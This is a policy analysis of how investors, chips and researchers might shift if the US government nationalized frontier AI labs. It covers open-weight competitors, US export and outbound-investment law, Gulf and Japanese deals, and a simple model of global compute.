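Investors are valuing these companies highly relative to their revenue. DeepSeek's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in September, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, so its valuation is about 90 times revenue. Moonshot's is about 50 times revenue, or 25 times if its revenue doubles by December as expected. Anthropic, which charges much more for its models, was valued at about 26 times revenue.

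An American investor might not be able to buy the shares. In April, Chinese regulators told Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it, according to *China to curb US investment in tech companies* (The Indian Express). *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington widened its own restrictions in October. Gulf investors have more freedom. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round for Zhipu in 2024. Others could invest through Moonshot's planned Hong Kong listing, which may raise up to $5 billion.

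Even so, they would be exposed to action by the US and Chinese governments. US officials accuse Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable model and acquiring Nvidia chips illegally, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Chinese regulators have opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### Open-weight developers in the United States

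Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, is the nearest American equivalent. Nvidia led its $2 billion round, and the company promised to publish frontier models. If the government nationalized the closed labs, Reflection might be a less tempting target than a closed lab that was still private, since the government could already download whatever Reflection had published. The government might still want its researchers and chips. And if the government had nationalized the labs because it feared AI was dangerous, it would probably be more eager to stop a company that gives its models to everyone.

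Nvidia and Meta, like Xiaomi in China, fund their models from other businesses. An investor who bought Meta shares to support open-weight AI would mostly own an advertising company, and couldn't be sure that Meta would keep releasing open weights. Meta became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, but it released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

### How far behind the open models are

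Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, though the margins of error overlap.

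Open models may lag by more than four months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers can't prepare for. It cautions that private testers often use outside hosts, which may run the open models badly.

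The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that open models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity and by about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a shorter estimate using a different index, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, Anthropic's Fable 5 was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2.

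A lag of this size may not matter much to many customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### Whether the lag would last

Open-weight developers can follow the closed labs with much less computation. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 in January 2026. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150, and Epoch very roughly estimates that its training took eleven times as many calculations. Better methods explain some of the difference, and so does knowing which approaches had already worked for others.

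Some developers may also save effort by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. US officials accuse Moonshot of doing this with Fable. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design. If the accusation is right, open-weight developers would lose a useful source of training material once the state lab stopped selling access.

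Moonshot's models gained 6 points on Epoch's index in the five and a half months to April 2026. If the nationalized labs stopped improving altogether, Moonshot would need about seven months at that rate to close an 8-point gap, or about fifteen if losing access to stronger models halved its rate of progress. If the labs slowed down instead of stopping, catching up would take longer, but the lag would still shrink.

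If the state lab kept improving in secret, the lag might grow, and nobody outside the government could measure it. Investors would care less about this lag than about the best model on sale. That model would probably be Google's if the government had left Google alone, but it might be an open-weight model if the government had taken every American frontier lab.

An open-weight developer that caught up would then have to pay for its own failed experiments instead of learning from other labs' successes. Its rivals could learn from its published models. It would have a strong reason to keep its next model closed, as Alibaba and Meta have done with some of theirs. Investors might insist on this, in which case money invested in open-weight AI after a takeover could finance another closed lab.

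### Investment in application companies

Investors could instead invest in application companies, which need much less money than the labs because most of them don't train large models. Crunchbase counted about $202 billion of venture investment in AI in 2025, with about $80 billion going to developers of general models. The rest went to applications, data centers, robotics and other areas, so applications probably received less than the labs, and that money was split among thousands of companies.

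Individual funding rounds are small too. In late 2025 Sierra raised $350 million for customer-service software, Cognition $400 million for a coding assistant and Harvey $160 million for legal software. Together these rounds came to less than 1% of OpenAI's March round. The fund in the earlier example, with $40 billion to spend after full compensation, could pay for a hundred rounds the size of Cognition's. If many investors tried to put their money into such firms at once, they would mostly raise share prices.

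Databricks can take larger sums. MGX joined a $5 billion Databricks round that valued the company at $190 billion, according to Varghese. Databricks occasionally trains models. It spent about $10 million on DBRX in 2024, but has since signed agreements worth about $100 million each to offer customers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Whether application companies would be good substitutes for the labs depends on what the state did with the models they rely on.

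### If the state lab sells on equal terms

If the state lab sold its models to every company at the same price, most application companies could carry on as before. Some would do better. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding assistants that compete with Cognition's, and a state lab might leave such products to private companies.

Lower prices would help too, at least for a while. Suppose an application company earns $100 million a year and spends $50 million on access to models. If the state halved the price of access, the company would have $25 million more a year. But its competitors would also pay less, and some of the saving would eventually reach customers. Companies with something their competitors lack, such as a hospital's records or a law firm's trust, would keep more of the saving. The companies most likely to fail are those that add little to the model, because anyone could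 copy them at the new price.

Cheap government models would hurt Moonshot, Mistral and any private American lab, and give private investors a strong reason to move their money from models to applications.

### If the state lab restricts access

The government might sell only to American companies, or only to customers it had vetted. It might also keep its newest model to itself and sell an older one. Approved companies would then have access that their unapproved competitors couldn't buy. Large firms and defense contractors would qualify most easily, since they already have staff who deal with government security rules, while a ten-person company might wait months for permission.

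Foreign application companies would have to find another supplier. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand toward foreign providers and unofficial channels. The evidence is mainly chip smuggling and employees' use of AI tools their employers have banned, so it supports the general tendency better than it supports any forecast of how many customers would leave.

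A company with only one model supplier would be in the most danger. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of the Claude access it sold to Windsurf, a coding application that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf survived by promoting Google's Gemini and letting customers connect their own Claude accounts. It could do so because other good models were on sale, and there would be fewer of those if the government restricted several labs at once.

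Some large American companies have already made it easier for themselves to switch to Chinese models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending by steering employees toward cheaper models, including Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*. Techzine's *DeepSeek reaches a valuation of over 50 billion dollars* reported in June that Microsoft had considered a modified DeepSeek model for one of its Copilot products. But a government that restricted its own lab's models might also forbid American companies to use Chinese ones.

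### If the state lab withdraws

If the state lab stopped selling to the public, every application company that used its models would have to replace them. Savings from cheaper models might offset some of the harm. For example, a company with $100 million in revenue might spend half of it on models. If it switched to an open-weight model at a tenth of the price, it could lose almost half of its revenue and still have as much left after model costs as before.

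Such a company could switch today, but it would lose customers to competitors that still used the best models. After a withdrawal, those competitors wouldn't have the best models either. Companies with undemanding tasks, such as answering routine customer questions or summarizing documents, might well become more profitable. Companies whose product only works with the very best models would fail, because customers won't pay for unfinished work. For example, a programming assistant that can finish a long task with one model may make a fatal mistake halfway through with a slightly weaker one.

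Prices might also rise. OpenAI and Anthropic rent an enormous number of servers, and if the government kept these, the labs' former customers would compete for the remaining servers. Hosts and the labs still in private hands, possibly including Google, would gain most. Databricks would be well placed because it already offers models from several suppliers.

### Money that trains models and money that uses them

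An application company that raises money spends part of it on models, but little of that pays for training new ones. Suppose it raises $1 billion and spends $400 million on K3 through a cloud company. At the 30% share Moonshot is seeking, Moonshot would receive $120 million. If it spent half of that on training, $60 million of the original $1 billion would help fund a new model. Epoch lists DeepSeek-V3.2's license as unrestricted, so if the application company used that model instead, DeepSeek might receive nothing. An investor who bought DeepSeek's shares would finance its training much more directly.

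Using an existing model is also becoming cheaper much faster than training a leading one. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Application companies could therefore grow quickly while adding little to the labs' training costs, unless they began to train frontier models themselves. They would have the strongest reason to do so after a withdrawal, when no supplier sold what they needed, but few could afford it.

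### Labs, chipmakers and data centers left in private hands

If the government took only OpenAI and Anthropic, new shares in Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX would be close substitutes for investors who want to finance training. MGX already owns part of SpaceX, and its directors noted in October that the company's revenue from leasing out computing capacity was growing faster.

Chipmakers may appeal to investors who expect AI to grow but can't tell which lab will lead. Nvidia would sell chips to a state lab as readily as to a private one, but it hardly needs investors' money, and it would lose sales if the state bought fewer chips than the labs had planned to. Smaller chip designers need outside capital more. One of them, Cerebras, raised $1.1 billion in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's G42 was for a time its largest customer.

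Data centers can absorb much more capital. The purchase of Aligned Data Centers by MGX and its partners valued the company at about $40 billion, more than eleven times Mistral's September round. Most of that was for buildings that already existed or were planned, so the further $5 billion the buyers committed better indicates how much they will add. The owner of a data center can rent it to a state lab, a private lab or an application company, so investors don't have to predict which of these will succeed. But much of the demand comes from the labs, so a government that canceled OpenAI's and Anthropic's leases would hurt data-center owners just as displaced investors were considering investing in data centers.

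### Robotics and drug discovery

Robotics would suit SoftBank if it had money left to invest. It agreed in October 2025 to buy the robot business of the Swiss company ABB for about $5.4 billion, and in January 2026 it led a $1.4 billion round for Skild AI, which trains models to control many kinds of robot. Those models wouldn't replace Claude or ChatGPT. The levy in the Sanders bill would also apply to large robotics companies.

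AI drug discovery has already attracted more money than any foreign lab in the previous section. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion and then another $5 billion, with MGX taking part both times. The $7.1 billion total is about twice what Mistral raised in September. Isomorphic plans to spend the $5 billion on its drug-design software and the medicines it is developing. Testing medicines in patients is slow and expensive, so much of the money will probably go to laboratories and hospitals.

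## How US law could hold back money, chips and researchers

The US government has much stronger legal powers over an AI company's chips than over its investors' money or its researchers' careers. After a takeover, different laws would apply to remaining private labs that tried to leave the country, American investors who sent money abroad, foreign investors who redirected money they already controlled, and researchers who took jobs elsewhere.

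| Movement | Main legal powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A US lab relocates | Export controls; emergency economic powers | The emergency powers require a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property |
| US investors fund foreign labs | Outbound investment rules; emergency economic powers | Current outbound rules cover only companies with ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau |
| Foreign investors fund other labs | Emergency powers over assets in the United States; conditions on chip sales | Little authority over money already abroad |
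| Researchers leave | Trade-secret law, secrecy agreements, controls on technical knowledge | No general power to stop people from emigrating or changing jobs |

### A lab that tries to leave

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a lab could not become independent of the US government unless it moved its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad. Export controls require a license to send listed technology, including the chips, out of the country, even if a lab is shipping its own chips to its own building overseas. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier lab would have to move millions from data centers that the government could easily watch.

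The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, covers much of the rest. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He can then act without Congress to block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A departing lab would need foreign landlords, banks and suppliers, so the president could almost certainly find a transaction to block. Redwood expects these powers to cover the lab's funds and model weights too.

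A lab could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but Redwood thinks the lab would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Chipmakers that depend on American equipment would be afraid to supply the lab, and international banks would avoid it to protect their American business.

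Limits on IEEPA could help a lab in court. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorize tariffs. Redwood considers that case different because tariffs are taxes, not outright prohibitions. If so, the president could still forbid an investor to send money abroad, but not charge her a fee for permission. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. A lab might argue that model weights are information too, though the exemption is weaker for anything already under export controls.

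Redwood's legal argument is convincing for a lab that tries to move all at once. Its political argument is harder to test because no frontier lab has tried such a move. Redwood expects Washington to block even a move to an allied country, and points out that the US has threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions on China and used sanctions to make Europe comply with its Iran policy. But in those cases Washington wanted allies' help against a rival, which is easier to justify than keeping an industry out of an allied country.

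US legal barriers to moving abroad would matter to investors in the American labs that are still private, because those labs could not escape a second round of nationalization by relocating. That would make them riskier investments than labs already based abroad. A nationalized lab would belong to the government and could not leave even without these barriers.

### American investors

Redwood concedes that these measures "probably don't prevent individuals leaving with their private money". An investor who has received cash for her OpenAI shares can buy part of a French lab with a bank transfer, without having to take chips or model weights out of the country.

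The main law on such transfers is the Outbound Investment Security Program, which the Treasury Department has run since January 2025. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under US law and anyone in the United States, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). It covers investments in semiconductor, quantum technology and AI companies, but only if those companies have certain ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau. Investments in Mistral, Cohere, Sakana and the other allied labs described earlier would normally fall outside it.

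US law allows some investment even in Chinese labs. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the program prohibits some AI investments, requires investors to report others and leaves the rest unrestricted. Prohibited investments include those in AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and in systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Investors must report investments in companies that train smaller systems, down to 10²³ calculations. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with an amount between those two limits. On size alone, an American fund could have backed Moonshot at that point if it told the Treasury, although Chinese regulators might have stopped it. Kimi K3 is much larger and may well have crossed the upper limit.

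The tighter American restrictions proposed in October 2026 would ban covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) notes that this would include companies that extend another developer's model, such as by building an agent on it. The restrictions would also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the former Maduro government in Venezuela. The Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027.

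The US Treasury's proposal would still exempt publicly traded shares, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Americans could therefore still buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong. The proposal would mainly restrict American investment in private funding rounds, which give a lab new money.

The Treasury has little experience stopping large investments. It has received about 100 notifications since its outbound investment program began, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Its first fine was $200,000, for a company whose subsidiary invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics business without reporting it, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

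Congress named the countries in the 2025 law behind the proposal, so the Treasury probably could not add France by itself. The president could try IEEPA instead. President Biden used it to create the outbound program, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

The US has restricted investment even in allied countries. In January 1968 President Johnson nearly halted new transfers of American capital for direct investment in continental Western Europe to protect the dollar. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, whose peacetime emergency powers Congress later replaced with IEEPA. American companies kept expanding in Europe by borrowing there, and the controls ended in 1974. This suggests that Washington could restrict transfers to European labs, but that companies able to borrow abroad would find other funding.

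### Foreign investors

US outbound investment rules do not apply to MGX if the Abu Dhabi fund invests in a Paris lab. They could apply to an American at the fund who knowingly directed a prohibited investment in China. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews a small subset of foreign investment in the US, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). It could obstruct a foreign fund that wanted to replace its OpenAI shares with control of another American lab, but it has no authority over a purchase in France.

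The government could more easily stop compensation from leaving the country. A payment to MGX in a New York bank account is property in which a foreigner has an interest, so IEEPA applies to it more clearly than to an American's savings. In 2022 President Biden used the law to block about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York.

Freezing the compensation paid to a friendly government's fund would do Washington serious harm. While the freeze lasted, the fund would be no better off than if it had received nothing. Other foreign investors would notice, and the Treasury might need them to lend it the money for the takeover. It would be safer to release the money and bargain over the chips that the fund's owners want to buy.

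### The chip rules in late 2026

American companies design most leading AI chips, and the manufacturers in Asia that make them use American software and equipment. US export controls therefore cover many chips made abroad. Shipping a chip from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in France can require the US government's permission, even if the chip never enters the United States.

Sellers do not currently need a license to export chips to most allied buyers, including those in France, Britain, Canada and Japan. Until November 2026, they needed one for about 40 countries, and for any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Qatar are among the 40. A rule that took effect on 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If GIC spent its Anthropic compensation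 on a lab at home in Singapore, the lab's chip suppliers would now need a license.

The same rule limits how much computing power foreign data centers can rent to Chinese companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that the rule does not ban American chips from data centers in allied countries. But a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, counts for almost 16,000 units, so the limit is only about 760 H100s. An investor who built a campus like the one at Fouju would have to consider how much of its computing power would go to Chinese companies.

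Washington also keeps some control over chips after they are sold. A data center with chips already installed needs new permission if it starts renting too many of them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

American companies are exempt from the license requirement in the five newly added countries, provided they file regular reports. The simplest option for an investor who wanted to build in Malaysia would therefore be to lease the site to Amazon or Microsoft. Her money would leave the United States, but the American company leasing the site would control the chips.

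The November rule also includes a way to add more countries, so Washington could require licenses for France if it wanted to slow Mistral down. It could do this without refusing any applications because, at the rate frontier costs are rising, a lab that waits six months for a license will need 40% to 90% more money to match the leaders.

Chip controls could also stop a sovereign fund from financing its own chip designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that factories need a license to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Designers from many allied countries can qualify for authorization, but those from Israel, for example, cannot.

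### What the UAE agreed to

Washington has already used chips to attract Gulf money. In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later the two governments signed an AI agreement. According to press reports, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Access to the chips depends on the UAE's commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

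The permissions that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 7% of the reported yearly total. That would still be about twice as many chips as Mistral's site near Paris has. The authorization doesn't show how many chips were delivered, and public delivery counts are rare. Microsoft said that month that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 older Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE under earlier licenses and had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

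In July 2026 the United States dropped the license requirement for approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The list does not include Anthropic or any European lab, and the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations. Mistral would need Washington's approval to build a data center in Abu Dhabi with MGX's money.

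G42 and Core42 have US approval to get chips only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. An Emirati company may therefore have to become American to be sure of getting chips, which would tie it to the United States more closely than any investment pledge.

It is unclear how strictly the UAE must match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States. If it must match dollar for dollar, and MGX has $20 billion of compensation, at most $10 billion can go to data centers in the UAE. But if earlier purchases such as Aligned Data Centers count, MGX might be free to spend all of it at home. The condition concerns chips that go to the UAE, so it doesn't prevent MGX from buying shares in a French lab.

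The Commerce Department valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Official US statistics have put that investment in the tens of billions, so the larger figure probably includes other holdings or promised investments.

### Saudi Arabia and Japan

Saudi Arabia promised in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the United States, and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion that November. That is close to its annual GDP, so much of the money may never arrive. Humain received the same permission as G42, for up to 35,000 chips, and had to accept security and reporting requirements. Saudi Arabia did not get the license exemption that the UAE received in July 2026, so the US government can review each new purchase.

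The Saudi pledge seems to restrict Humain's money less than the UAE's matching commitment restricts G42's. Humain could invest compensation for its xAI stake in a foreign lab without breaking any published condition of its chip license, but it would still have to consider how the Commerce Department might treat its next application.

Japan's agreement is stricter but does not concern chip purchases. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in exchange for lower tariffs. The US president can select projects until January 2029, and Japan has at least 45 business days after each selection to provide the money. If Japan declines, the United States can raise tariffs. The two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has recovered an agreed amount, after which the United States receives 90%.

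The first three projects, announced in February 2026, came to about $36 billion, most of it for a gas power plant in Ohio run by a SoftBank subsidiary. The money comes largely through loans and guarantees from Japanese state institutions. SoftBank owes nothing under the pledge, so these terms wouldn't restrict how it used its compensation for OpenAI, though it would still have its own debts to repay. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling weakened part of the threat behind the agreement, but the tariffs on Japanese cars rest on a different law.

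Japan's $550 billion pledge could still reduce the public money available for an alternative to the American labs. Japan planned to spend ¥1 trillion on domestic AI models, about 1% of that amount. A takeover might change the government's priorities, because a Japanese prime minister would find it difficult to keep paying for American power plants if Washington had seized SoftBank's largest investment without fair compensation.

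### Researchers

The US government has no general power to keep AI researchers in the country. It can revoke a citizen's passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981, but that case concerned a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) exempts ordinary travel from the restrictions it authorizes. California, where many of the researchers live, also voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

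Visas and security clearances might drive some researchers away. Clearances normally require American citizenship, so if a nationalized lab demanded them from everyone, its foreign researchers would lose their jobs. Those on common work visas would usually have 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave, and foreign labs would have many experienced people to hire. The research group MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States.

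The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models caused a similar problem. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the government required a license before any foreign person could use the models, even one living in the United States. This followed an old principle in export law that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it. If the government applied such an order to everyone inside a lab, some researchers there would need permission to work on the lab's own models.

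In November the Commerce Department removed a special export category for model weights. It still controls software and technical knowledge related to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Published research is generally exempt. A researcher who learned to train good models from experience and public papers therefore has more freedom than a chip engineer who can design a controlled processor.

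Trade-secret law stops people from taking documents more easily than it stops them from using their skills. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied more than a thousand files, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of China. A researcher who takes no files can still break the law by revealing a secret method, but federal law does not let a court block her new job merely because of what she knows.

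Staff who did classified work would have to keep the information secret for life and could go to prison for leaking it. A 2022 law also limits the national-security work that people who leave sensitive intelligence jobs can do for foreign governments or companies those governments finance. Congress could extend this law to staff at a nationalized lab, which would make it much harder for them to join G42 than a privately financed lab in Paris.

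In October 2022, Washington also began requiring Americans to get licenses before supporting advanced chip production in China, and several Chinese chip companies soon lost American staff. The government could try a similar rule for AI research, but applying it to labs in allied countries would be a much bigger step.

Redwood doubts that researchers could compete with American labs using only what they remember. Redwood may be right about a lab that wants to keep its lead, but an investor might be satisfied with one that kept up with Mistral and sold to customers who had lost access to Claude.

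### The cost of denying chips to allies

Washington would probably hurt a foreign lab badly for several years by denying it chips. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That was less than half the number the UAE was reportedly going to receive each year, and most of Huawei's chips were for customers in China. Huawei has presumably increased its production since.

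A lab that switched to Chinese chips could also lose its remaining access to American ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate US export rules. Few investors would want to put billions of dollars into a lab that took that risk.

US allies have objected to American limits on chip exports before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses for advanced chip exports worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from partners and allies. If Washington restricted chips to France after nationalizing OpenAI, European governments would have reason to fear that it wanted a monopoly on the best models.

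They could also retaliate. Mistral's Dutch investor ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could delay exports or maintenance of these machines, though they contain American parts, and a dispute would hurt both sides. A less drastic response would be to buy more from China. Chinese chips might be a poor substitute at first, but foreign orders would help Huawei pay for better ones. Woodward and Rogoyski already recommend open-weight models as a hedge against losing American access, and many of the best are Chinese.

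The government's reason for the takeover would affect how far it was willing to go in restricting foreign labs. If it wanted to slow AI down because it thought the technology was dangerous, letting Mistral buy unlimited chips would undermine the policy, so it would have to persuade its allies to accept limits or impose them itself. If it wanted to beat China, it would have little reason to weaken French or Japanese labs. It would more likely let them buy chips if they turned away Chinese customers, and perhaps ask their governments to invest in American data centers in return.

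## Whether global frontier compute would shrink or move

Nationalizing the US labs could change the world's frontier compute in three ways. The labs would lose compute that private investors would have paid for, the US government might buy some in its place, and developers elsewhere might buy more with the money that investors had withdrawn. The net effect is:

change in world compute = S + E − L

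Here S is the compute the state adds, E is the compute others add elsewhere, and L is the privately financed American compute lost. Each quantity is a difference from what would have happened without a takeover, so the change can be negative even while the number of chips keeps growing. If an investor moves her money from OpenAI to an American lab that is still private, L gets smaller and E stays the same.

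The diversion ratio is the part of E that redirected money pays for, divided by L. All the lost compute would reappear elsewhere at a ratio of 1, and none would at 0.

### A worked example

Suppose investors stop paying for 30 units of American compute but keep 70% of the money in AI. If half of that money buys compute, and compute costs 20% more abroad, it adds 30 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 8.75 units elsewhere. The diversion ratio is 8.75/30, or 0.29, and the state must fund the other 21.25 units to keep the world total constant. These inputs are illustrative rather than estimated, and the table varies them.

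| Assumption changed | Units added elsewhere | Diversion ratio | Units the state must fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | 0.29 | 21.25 |
| 40% of the money stays in AI | 5 | 0.17 | 25 |
| 90% stays in AI | 11.25 | 0.38 | 18.75 |
| A quarter of the AI money buys compute | 4.4 | 0.15 | 25.6 |
| 80% of the AI money buys compute | 14 | 0.47 | 16 |
| Compute costs 50% more abroad | 7 | 0.23 | 23 |
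| Compute costs the same abroad | 10.5 | 0.35 | 19.5 |
| All three unfavorable values | 2 | 0.07 | 28 |
| All three favorable values | 21.6 | 0.72 | 8.4 |

The share of the money that buys compute has the widest range because it depends so much on what investors choose. Nearly all the money spent building data centers goes to compute, but very little does when an investor buys existing shares in Meta or backs a company that sells legal software.

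If a unit cost $10 billion, the 30 units would cost $300 billion, less than the $335 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026. The state would have to find about $213 billion to replace the money investors had not moved elsewhere. It could get some of that from the labs' customers if it kept selling to them. A government that took over the labs to slow AI down might not want to replace the compute at all.

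Foreign costs matter less, partly because chips make up most of the expense and sell for roughly similar prices everywhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's 300-megawatt Colossus at $7 billion, or about $23 billion per gigawatt. Humain has invited bids to build a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026), or $10 billion per gigawatt, presumably without the chips. At those prices, a building that cost 50% more would raise the total cost by only about 15%.

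The example also leaves out compensation. With full compensation, the fund described earlier would have $40 billion to invest: $30 billion for its existing shares and the $10 billion it had set aside for new ones. That is four times the $10 billion the lab had lost. If every investor were in the same position and the other assumptions held, the diversion ratio would be about 1.17, and world compute would rise even if the state bought nothing. With half compensation, the ratio would be 0.73.

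These higher ratios are probably out of reach. Foreign labs could use perhaps $15 billion a year, on the rough estimate given earlier, so most of the money would have to go into data centers for other users. Government borrowing to pay the compensation would also draw some money away from AI.

### How the supply of chips would respond

The example assumes that chip prices don't change and that factories make as many chips as buyers want. Neither would be true in the first year or two after a takeover.

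The data centers that OpenAI and Anthropic already use would stay where they are. The labs rent most of them, often from hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies could keep renting out their servers, either to the state or to other tenants.

The world's supply of AI compute depends more on new construction than on existing data centers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, about 70% of the compute in use at any time is less than a year old. A takeover that kept every data center running but stopped new construction for a year would leave the world with less than a third of the compute it would otherwise have had.

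Chips already in production could go to other buyers, much as a data center site near Amarillo, Texas, found a new prospective tenant in 2026. The cloud company TensorWave had agreed in August to lease up to 650 megawatts there from the developer Fermi, but the two missed their deadline and Fermi ended the deal. An unnamed hyperscaler then made a preliminary commitment to 600 megawatts and promised $200 million in advance, but had not yet signed a lease, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*.

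Fermi was looking for a tenant while large companies were still competing for capacity. If two of the biggest customers stopped ordering at once, sellers might have to cut prices. Lower prices would attract universities, smaller companies and foreign governments that could not afford the chips before. Their purchases would add to E but not to the diversion ratio, because these buyers would be spending their own money.

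The fall in the world total would then depend on how strongly sellers and buyers responded to the lower price. If the state bought nothing, demand at the old price would be 21.25 units short of supply. If a 1% fall in price made sellers cut output by s% and buyers want d% more, the total would fall by roughly 21.25 × s/(s + d). If factories couldn't change their output, s would be zero and the total wouldn't fall, because buyers would take every chip at the lower price. If s and d were equal, the total would fall by about 10.6 units. If sellers refused any lower price, it would fall by the full 21.25.

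In the first months s would be close to zero, since the factories would already have started making the chips, but it would rise later. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and it has to plan new factories years before they produce anything. If it expected a takeover to reduce demand permanently, it would build fewer factories, and foreign labs would also have fewer chips to buy a few years later. The US government could prevent this by placing large orders well in advance.

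Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, so most of the demand for chips would remain after a takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the top labs' share may become much larger within a few years, in which case a later takeover would put more of the chip industry's sales at risk.

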